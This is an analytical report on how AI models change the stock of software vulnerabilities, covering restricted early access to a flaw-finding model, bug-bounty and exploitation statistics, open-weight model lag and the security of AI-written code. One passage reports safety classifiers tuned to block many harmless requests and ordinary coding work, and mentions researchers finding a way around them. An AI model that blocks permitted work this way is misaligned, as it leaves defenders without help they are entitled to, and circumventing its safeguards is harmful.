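Outside researchers who search vendors' software for bug bounties had no access to Mythos Preview but now had to compete with vendors' staff who did. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on the 13 firms' software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it than one who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' software. Researchers were as likely to be active as before.

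Total outside reports of flaws in the 13 firms' code roughly tripled, mostly because of newcomers. Reports fell by about half among the established researchers most exposed to the new competition, but the abstract describes this decline as if it applied to outside researchers in general. Part of the decline may also continue a trend that had begun in 2025.

The move could help vendors without access, since more people would be searching their code. The benefit looks small so far. The study covers 981 researchers who did most of their 2024 work on the 13 firms' software. Before the launch, they each reported an average of about 0.02 flaws a month in other vendors' software. Even if that rate rose by the full estimated amount for all of them, other vendors would receive reports of about 28 more flaws a month.

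### Why the exploited share fell

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the 13 firms' flaws within a month of publication. Afterwards, this share fell by about two thirds relative to the share for Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not measurably change, so the lower share does not show that attacks fell.

A share can fall simply because the total grows. Suppose that the firms publish 1,000 flaws, of which attackers exploit 14. The firms then use AI to find more flaws, and attackers use none of the additional ones:

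| Flaws published | Flaws exploited | Share exploited | Fall in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 | 1.40% | |
| 2,190 | 14 | 0.64% | 54% |
| 3,110 | 14 | 0.45% | 68% |

The second and third rows use Mosk's estimated increases of 119 and 211 per cent. Growth in disclosures alone could therefore explain most or all of the fall in the share, even if users faced as many exploited flaws as before. Mosk reaches the same conclusion and calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

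The decline also depends on the comparison group. Over one month, it is statistically significant against Chinese firms but not against the 26 other large firms, and over three months the reverse is true. The Chinese figures are based on very few cases. In the main study period, attackers exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months of publication, compared with 59 at the firms with access. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also takes much longer to appear, a median of 175 days after publication.

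#### How much the count can rule out

Mosk compared the number of exploited flaws with the 26 large firms, using flaws published up to May 2026. Converting the estimates and their standard errors gives these approximate 95 per cent ranges:

| Flaws exploited | Lowest plausible change | Highest plausible change |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month | −54% | +164% |
| Within three months | −68% | +38% |
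| For the first time after disclosure, within three months | −78% | +191% |

Mosk writes that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks, which is true of the three-month figure but not the other two. The last row is the most relevant to whether disclosures help attackers, because it excludes flaws that attackers were already using. On this evidence, attacks on the remaining flaws could have fallen by three quarters or almost tripled.

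The comparison also misses the steep rise in CISA's KEV catalog from August, because it includes only flaws that the firms had published by May and follows each for at most three months.

The trend in public exploit code is less reassuring than the trend in attacks. The number of the firms' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding targets. If so, the extra flaws were harmless partly because attackers were busy with other targets, and automated attack systems like those Google described in November would weaken that protection.

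#### Zero-days

Most of the fall in the share of flaws that were exploited came from zero-days. The chance that attackers were already using a flaw when it became public fell by about 70 per cent relative to Chinese firms and about 60 per cent relative to the other large firms.

The zero-day share could also fall without any reduction in attacks. Vendors often learn of a zero-day because someone has noticed an attack, whereas AI finds flaws by reading code, before anyone has seen them exploited. Adding thousands of these flaws to the total lowers the zero-day share almost automatically. If defenders were getting to flaws before attackers did, the number of zero-days should have fallen, but it did not.

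The zero-day result adds some evidence because attackers were apparently not using the extra flaws at the time of disclosure, which gave the firms a chance to remove them first. It is unknown whether attackers would ever have found those flaws.

A real decline might take longer to appear. Mosk points out that before the project began, attackers had already largely developed the zero-days they used between April and September. The firms also have only about four zero-days a month, so one would expect eight in the two months after launch that the comparison with other large firms covers. Chance alone could easily produce anything from three to 14, so two months of data could not have shown a decline even if access had halved the expected number to four.

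### How long the head start lasts

Defenders keep their advantage only until attackers have a comparable model. That model will most likely be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated on 16 October 2026 that the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a gap of four to seven months for two earlier Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

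If the usual lag of six to seven months held for Mythos Preview, counting from 7 April, an open-weight equivalent was due between 7 October and 7 November 2026. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, which would be December at the earliest.

On some tasks the gap may have closed sooner. In August Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on the exploit-writing test ExploitBench, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. US government testers had earlier measured Mythos Preview at 57.2 per cent. The two evaluations may have used different settings, and Mythos 5 was already well ahead of both models, at 78.0 per cent in Z.ai's comparison.

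#### Comparing the head start with the queues

Before the launch, the 13 firms took an average of about 109 days to fix a flaw that the Zero Day Initiative reported, according to Mosk's data. In 2025, organisations took a median of 43 days to patch all their machines against a KEV flaw. Adding the two gives about 152 days from report to complete installation.

| Organisation | Days until an open-weight equivalent | Days left to find and confirm a flaw |
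|---|---|---|
| Launch partner, from 7 April | 183 to 214 | 31 to 62 |
| Member from 2 June | 127 to 158 | At most 6 |

So a launch partner had a month or two to find flaws whose fixes would reach most users in time, while an organisation that joined in June had almost no time. Firms may fix flaws they find themselves faster than those outsiders report, which would leave more time. But most flaws are not in the KEV catalog, and organisations probably install patches for them more slowly.

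Open-source projects needed far more time to patch flaws than the head start gave them. At their pace between May and November, maintainers would take about four years to patch the flaws that Anthropic had already reported.

For some flaws, defenders lose their advantage as soon as developers publish the corrected code. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users could install the update. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. A browser maker can shorten the time between publishing a fix and releasing the update, but this is harder for a Linux distribution or a maker of industrial equipment.

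### The dispute over restricted release

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the main argument for restricting the model, that the software industry needed time to prepare. Mosk's results give this some support, since large vendors used the time to publish many more serious flaws and there is no clear sign that attackers benefited. A public release in April would have given both sides the model on the same day, before the fixes existed.

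In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security specialist Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and criticises Anthropic for withholding details when almost nothing had been patched. If he is right about the model, restricting it gave defenders little extra time. The British and American government tests contradict this at least for carrying out attacks and writing exploits, where Mythos Preview was clearly ahead. His complaint about patches was fair when Anthropic published its May figures, and still largely applied to open-source software in November.

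Even a delay of a few months before attackers get comparable models is enough for defenders to fix some vulnerabilities and distribute the patches. Tom Uren therefore goes too far when he argues, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), that freely available models have made the question of early access moot. But his argument is a good reason not to plan a defence that assumes attackers will lack such models for years.

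#### Organisations left out

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. By then, the programme had offered access to about 200 organisations, at most one in a thousand of the estimated total.

Price is another barrier. After using their free credits, participants paid $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that Mythos Preview read and $125 per million that it wrote. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes a widening gap between "haves and have-nots" in cybersecurity.

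Releasing a model to everyone with safeguards reduces the inequality, but the safeguards hinder defenders. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and after Amazon researchers found a way around them in June, it added a classifier that blocks ordinary coding work more often. The access levels introduced in October let approved security teams avoid some of these blocks. These levels are open only to paying customers, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

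Access can also end without warning. The US order of 12 June barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was back after 19 days, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating the return of Mythos 5 for its partners abroad. A foreign hospital or water company that depended on the model to check its systems would have had to stop partway through.

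Mosk compares the exclusion of Chinese and Russian firms to an export control, although a private company imposed it. The exclusion also harms people in other countries who use Huawei, Lenovo and TP-Link products. Excluded countries can build their own tools. Z.ai has published a list of 2,436 flaws it found in 269 open-source projects and initially restricted GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Maintainers may therefore receive separate batches of AI findings from American and Chinese companies, with many duplicates.

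Earlier access to a model that finds flaws would not solve the main problem for small open-source projects, which is a shortage of maintainers' time. curl already received more valid reports in 2026 than its team could comfortably check. Anthropic has since moved some of its support towards repairs. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers, with patching among the priorities. Credits can pay for a model to draft a fix, but a maintainer still needs time to review it.

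## Judging whether AI-written code adds vulnerabilities

Developers now write much of their new code with AI, and that code has flaws of its own. If they release new flaws faster than defenders remove old ones, the vulnerability stock grows even while AI searches existing software more thoroughly. The number of new flaws depends on how many flaws the code contains, how much of it people use, and how many flaws someone catches before release:

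Flaws released = lines of code × flaws per line × (1 − share caught before release)

Suppose that AI lets a company write twice as much code, with 20 per cent fewer flaws per line. If its reviewers catch the same share of flaws as before, the company releases 1.6 times as many (2 × 0.8). Reviewers who used to catch half of the flaws would have to catch 69 per cent to keep the number released from rising.

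Most studies measure only how often AI-written code is flawed, and they usually do so in a laboratory. Researchers know far less about how much of this code is in use or what share of its flaws reviewers catch.

### Early studies of coding assistants

In 2021 Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early assistant that completes code as a programmer types, in situations where a security mistake was likely. According to *VibeGuard* (2026), Copilot produced vulnerable code in about 40 per cent of those situations.

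Two later studies compared programmers who had an AI assistant with programmers who did not. Perry and colleagues at Stanford found that those with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure, according to The AI Downside's *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* (2026). In *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval and colleagues asked students to write a small program in C, and those with an assistant made serious security mistakes at a rate at most 10 per cent higher than the others.

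The assistants in these studies are long out of date, but the two user studies are still useful because they had a comparison group, which most newer tests lack.

### Tests of current coding agents

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read a project's files, build the program and run tests. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on 450 tasks based on 150 real flaws. For each flaw, they removed a function, a file or a larger part of the project and asked the agent to write the missing code. The instructions described what the code should do but didn't mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether the original attack still succeeded.

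The agents produced working code in 73.6 to 91.3 per cent of tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the best security result, with code that both worked and withstood the attack in 25.1 per cent of tasks. The other five scored between 16.4 and 24.7 per cent. Results varied widely by type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Tasks with working and secure code, all six agents |
|---|---|
| Memory errors | 34.3% |
| Injection (input that the program runs as a command) | 23.9% |
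| Access control | 18.3% |
| Server tricked into contacting a forbidden address | 2.4% |
| Disclosure of private information | 0.7% |

Agents did best when the defence was a local check, such as whether some data fits in the space reserved for it, and worst when it depended on an unwritten policy, such as which data a user may see. A human programmer with the same instructions could have asked about the policy, but the agents couldn't because Wu and colleagues had switched off their tools for asking questions.

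These results do not show that AI writes less secure code than people do, or that three quarters of all AI-written code is vulnerable. Every task came from code where human developers had made a mistake, so the original human code would score zero on the security tests. Wu and colleagues also favoured flaws that were hard to fix.

Security specialists who studied 120 failed attempts found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original open-source code from memory, including its human-written flaw. Agents may also copy flaws from the surrounding code, the subject of *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026). Removing an old flaw could therefore also keep an agent from repeating it elsewhere in the project.

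#### The effect of a reminder

Wu and colleagues repeated the test with four of the agents after adding one sentence that asked for secure code.

| Agent | Working and secure without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the four agents, the reminder raised the score by 15 to 22 points and hardly changed how often the code worked. These agents could evidently write some defences that they left out unless asked. The reminder is easy to add, so companies that make coding agents could build it into their products. Even with it, more than half of the tasks ended without secure, working code, and the agents remained poor at protecting private information.

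### Whether newer models write safer code

Newer models write working code much more often, but there is little evidence that their working code is safer. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a study in which Ilya Kabanov tested four models on 200 tasks. The security company Checkmarx paid for the study. The models solved 83 to 95 per cent of the tasks, compared with 44 to 61 per cent for an earlier generation. Only 24 to 36 per cent of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to test for.

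In December 2025, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* reported that more than 70 per cent of the working code that agents wrote had exploitable flaws. Wu and colleagues' figures put the share at 72 per cent for GPT-5.6-Sol without the reminder. The two tests used different tasks, so they cannot measure a trend precisely, but they show no sign of a large improvement.

The longest series of tests comes from Veracode, which sells tools for finding flaws in code. According to its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), a model completes 80 short functions, five for each combination of four programming languages and four types of flaw. Each function can be written safely or unsafely, and the prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode then checks the code with its own scanner, without running it.

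The 2026 results by type of flaw are below. The July and October figures come from Vonk (2026), *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*.

| Share of tasks without the flaw | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection (input that alters a database command) | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting (input that runs as code in a visitor's browser) | 15% | 15% | 18% |
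| Log injection (input that falsifies a program's log) | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Published overall average | 55% | 56% | 62% |

Veracode (2026) called October's result the first meaningful gain since 2025. Vonk could not reconcile the higher average with the results for the four types of flaw, which average only 50.4 per cent. The spring figures have the same problem, because the four types average 49 per cent even though each had the same number of tasks.

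The breakdowns probably cover more models than the overall average does. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports July averages of 51 per cent for models built for coding and 52 per cent for general-purpose models, which could not combine to give the overall average of 56 per cent if all three figures covered the same models. If the breakdowns include many older models, a small rise in their averages could hide a larger rise among the newest models.

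The overall average also covered different models each time, 11 in July and 18 in October, so part of the six-point rise may come from the choice of models. The top score rose by only one percentage point in a year, from the 72 per cent that Veracode (2025) reported for GPT-5 Mini to 73 per cent, a difference of less than one task on an 80-task test. Veracode's October announcement compares the 73 per cent with a "previous high" of 68 per cent, which is lower than the GPT-5 Mini score.

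Veracode tests models without the tools, checks and human review that many developers use, so its results apply to first drafts. A scanner can also misjudge code, and Veracode benefits commercially from results that make scanning look necessary. But the independent tests of agents also found that far more of the agents' code worked than was safe.

Models that find thousands of flaws in other people's software also write flawed code. According to *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, a model's ability to find, exploit or repair flaws is separate from the security of the code it writes. Better scores on tests like ExploitBench are therefore not evidence that AI-written code is getting safer.

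### Flaws in real projects

Studies of real projects report lower flaw rates than laboratory tests, partly because most code does not involve a difficult security decision. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) scanned 7,703 GitHub files whose authors had credited an AI tool, nearly always ChatGPT, and found no identifiable flaw in 87.9 per cent. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 675 security-related changes that AI agents had proposed to software projects. A scanner reported at least one new problem in 15.4 per cent of them.

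Neither result shows whether people would have done better. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* makes the same point about most benchmarks and repository studies, which do not compare AI-written code with human code that does the same job. One large comparison, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), found that AI-written code was simpler but had more high-severity vulnerabilities.

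*SWE-chat* (2026) gives the rates at which people introduce vulnerabilities when working with and without AI agents. The researchers collected real coding sessions and ran a scanner on the project before and after each saved change. They separated changes that people wrote alone, changes that people and agents wrote together, and "vibe-coded" changes, where a person describes what the software should do and accepts the AI's code without reading it closely.

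| Who wrote the change | New scanner findings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| A person alone | 0.12 |
| A person and an agent together | 0.15 |
| An agent, through vibe coding | 0.47 |

The rate for joint work is only slightly higher than the human one, while the rate for vibe coding is almost four times as high. But the people and tasks in each group may have differed. Beginners may vibe-code more often, and agents may do more of the work on websites, where scanners find many familiar problems. Scanners can also raise false alarms, and they miss many flaws that depend on an unwritten policy.

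The example below applies these rates to a team that used to write 100,000 lines a year by hand and now writes 200,000 with AI. The last column gives the share of findings that extra review would have to remove to bring the total back to the original 12.

| Way of working | Lines a year | New findings | Share to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 100,000 | 12 | |
| All jointly with an agent | 200,000 | 30 | 60% |
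| Half jointly, half vibe-coded | 200,000 | 62 | 81% |
| All vibe-coded | 200,000 | 94 | 87% |

In this example, doubling the amount of code matters more than whether people write it alone or with the agent. Reading the AI's code still greatly reduces new findings. The team adds about a third as many when its members work with the agent as when they vibe-code everything.

### CVE records traced to AI-written code

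Researchers at Georgia Tech look for AI-written flaws that have already become public. Their tracker, Vibe Security Radar, works backwards from published security advisories:

1. It looks for the code change that fixed the flaw.
2. It uses the project's history to find the earlier change that introduced the faulty lines.
3. It checks that earlier change for signs of about 40 AI coding tools, such as a line naming the tool as co-author or a bot's email address.
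4. A language model reads both changes and judges whether the AI-marked one caused the flaw.

By 24 March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* listed 78 flaws, 43 of them high or critical. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* gives a slightly earlier count of 74, with about 18 in 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives monthly figures of 6 for January, 15 for February and 35 for March.

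The 78 flaws come from 46,831 advisories, but only 24 per cent of those had a fix that the tracker could use. That leaves about 11,200, of which the 78 are 0.7 per cent. This is not an estimate of AI's share, because most AI-written flaws could not have entered the count:

- Some tools leave no marks, and developers can remove the marks that others leave.
- The tracker cannot examine closed-source software or flaws without a public fix.
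- It knows only about flaws that someone has found and disclosed.

Georgia Tech's Hanqing Zhao calls the tracker's count of 78 flaws a lower bound in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Zhao's example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent program that has more than 300 advisories and seems to be largely vibe-coded. The team could confirm only about 20 cases because most signs of AI had disappeared from the program's history. If AI wrote all of OpenClaw's flaws, the tracker found about one in 15. If the ratio were the same for every project, the true count would be about 1,200, or 2.5 per cent of the advisories. OpenClaw may be an extreme case, so this is only a rough guide to how large the undercount could be.

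A few of the confirmed cases may be wrong, since a project's history can point to the wrong change and the language model can misjudge it. The rapid growth in early 2026 is also hard to interpret because OpenClaw accounts for about a quarter of the confirmed cases and half of the ten newest entries on the 24 March dashboard. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot account for most of the total, partly because they leave the clearest marks, so the list is a poor basis for ranking tools by safety.

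New flaws also take time to find. Many flaws in OpenBSD took more than two years to find, and most agent-written code is newer than that. AI search may find flaws sooner, but today's CVE records are still better evidence about code from earlier years than about code from 2026.

Flaws in AI-written code may also resemble each other more than flaws in human-written code do. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), a study of the top 1,000 GitHub projects and more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE records, found nearly identical insecure code in unrelated projects. The copies probably came from the same model. An attacker who can exploit one copy may be able to reuse that work on the others, even though no single CVE record or patch covers them all.

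### How much AI-written code people use

In organisations that have adopted AI coding tools, AI writes about half of all code that developers save to their projects, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). Veracode's press release for the report doesn't mention that the figure covers only those organisations, and gives it as if it applied to all code.

An AI share of one half could mean that AI doubled the amount of code, or that it wrote only what people would otherwise have written. These two cases have very different effects on the number of flaws. The saved code also includes tests, experiments and code that developers soon replace, none of which adds flaws to software in use.

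The risk from AI-written code also depends on what the code does. *AI Code in the Wild* found that from 2022 to 2025 AI mostly wrote tests, documentation and routine code that connects other parts of a program, while people wrote most of the core logic and security-critical settings. Agents have since taken on larger jobs, including whole features and design decisions, so those findings probably understate AI's role in sensitive code today.

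A count of flaws per line of code would miss mistakes made outside the code. *VibeGuard* discusses a leak of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which every line of the application was correct and the error was in the packaging settings.

### Review, safer languages and the removal of old flaws

AI can also check code before release. Anthropic introduced a tool for this, Claude Code Security, in February 2026. CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis* describes it as a likely direct competitor to established code scanners. NYU's Justin Cappos, who helped design a US government contest for AI security tools, was more cautious. He said in NYU's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection* that such tools had found and patched complex flaws better than expected, but that many AI-written bug reports were still "a lot of junk".

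Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a second model could help. Claude Fable 5 alone produced secure, working code for 25.1 per cent of tasks, but at least one of the six agents did so for 44 per cent. A team that ran all six would still have to identify which answer was secure. No agent produced secure, working code for the other 56 per cent of tasks, though an agent might still notice a flaw in finished code that it would have introduced if it had written the code itself.

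Human review also has limits. *AI Code in the Wild* found that people often act as the security check on AI-written changes. When they review only superficially, flaws last longer and spread to more files and projects. AI produces code faster than people can read it, so reviewers will likely have less time for each change unless a team hires more of them or limits how much code it accepts.

Rewriting old programs in a language such as Rust, which prevents most memory errors, could remove a whole class of serious flaws. AI makes such rewrites cheaper, though figures on how much software has been converted are hard to find. But a safer language would not prevent the mistakes agents make most often. In tests by Wu and colleagues, agents handled memory errors better than any other type of flaw and did worst on private data and forbidden addresses, where the choice of language gives little protection.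 A rewrite also replaces code that people have tested for years with new code that may contain different errors.

Removing old flaws is the largest measured offset. Mosk's estimate implies that 13 large firms fixed about 2,800 more flaws in six months than they would have without early access to Mythos Preview, and open-source maintainers had patched 629 of Anthropic's findings by November 2026. Both numbers are far larger than Georgia Tech's 78. However, fixes are easy to count because vendors announce them, while most new flaws go uncounted until someone finds them. Subtracting one count from the other would therefore make AI's effect look much better than it may be.

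AI's role in fixes is also hard to trace. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) searched the fixes behind GitHub's advisories for signs of coding agents. It calls the matches "candidate" cases because an instruction file for a coding agent shows that a project uses the agent, but not that the agent wrote the fix.

Ordinary development does not seem to reduce the number of flaws. In *SWE-chat*, changes added more scanner findings than they removed, whether people worked alone, with an agent or by vibe coding. A project therefore needs to search deliberately for old flaws to make its code safer.

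### Apps whose owners cannot check them

Someone who cannot program can now ask an AI for a booking system or customer database and put it online the same day. The owner can see whether the app works but not whether a stranger can read the customer list. Wu and colleagues cite reports of AI-written apps that stored passwords for other services in readable form or failed to check who was logging in, and attackers exploited some of these apps.

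Most of the process from report to installed patch does not work for such an app, because it usually has no CNA, security contact or maintainer who could judge a report. A finder has little reason to request a CVE number for an app that one shop uses, so the flaw is unlikely to appear in any database or scanner. The finder may be able to tell only the owner, who may not understand the message.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) looked for public projects with traces left by coding tools, then measured how much of each project AI had written. This method cannot find apps with private code, which probably include many that businesses use.

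Small apps can add up to a lot of exposure. If 100,000 apps each have one exploitable flaw that nobody ever fixes, they add 36.5 million exposed system-days a year. In the earlier example, a flaw in one program on 100,000 systems added 4.23 million in total, because administrators eventually installed the patch.

Automated attacks that take little effort can make even a shop's booking system a worthwhile target, especially if many apps have similar flaws. Many of these apps hold nothing valuable, though, so the number of system-days overstates the likely harm. The companies that host AI-built apps can best reduce that harm because they can scan every app on their platform and change unsafe default settings without waiting for each owner.

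### The net effect on the vulnerability stock

Georgia Tech's confirmed cases show that AI-written code is adding vulnerabilities to software in use, and the true number is almost certainly much higher. It is less certain whether AI adds more vulnerabilities than people would have added without it. The *SWE-chat* rates suggest that it adds more when people accept code without reading it, and that careful use adds about as many flaws per line as human work. Even with careful use, a large enough increase in the amount of code would raise the total number of flaws.

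Whether AI adds more flaws than it helps remove probably depends on the type of software. Large vendors and well-staffed projects can search both old and new code for flaws, and the number of flaws in their software may well be shrinking. A net increase is more likely in small apps and projects that nobody reviews, because AI adds code there and hardly anyone removes the flaws. The evidence does not show whether the total across all software is growing or shrinking.

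Users also receive fixes and new flaws through the same updates, as OpenBSD users did. If AI increases the amount of new code in each update, an administrator who installs every patch promptly will remove known flaws sooner but also receive more unknown ones.
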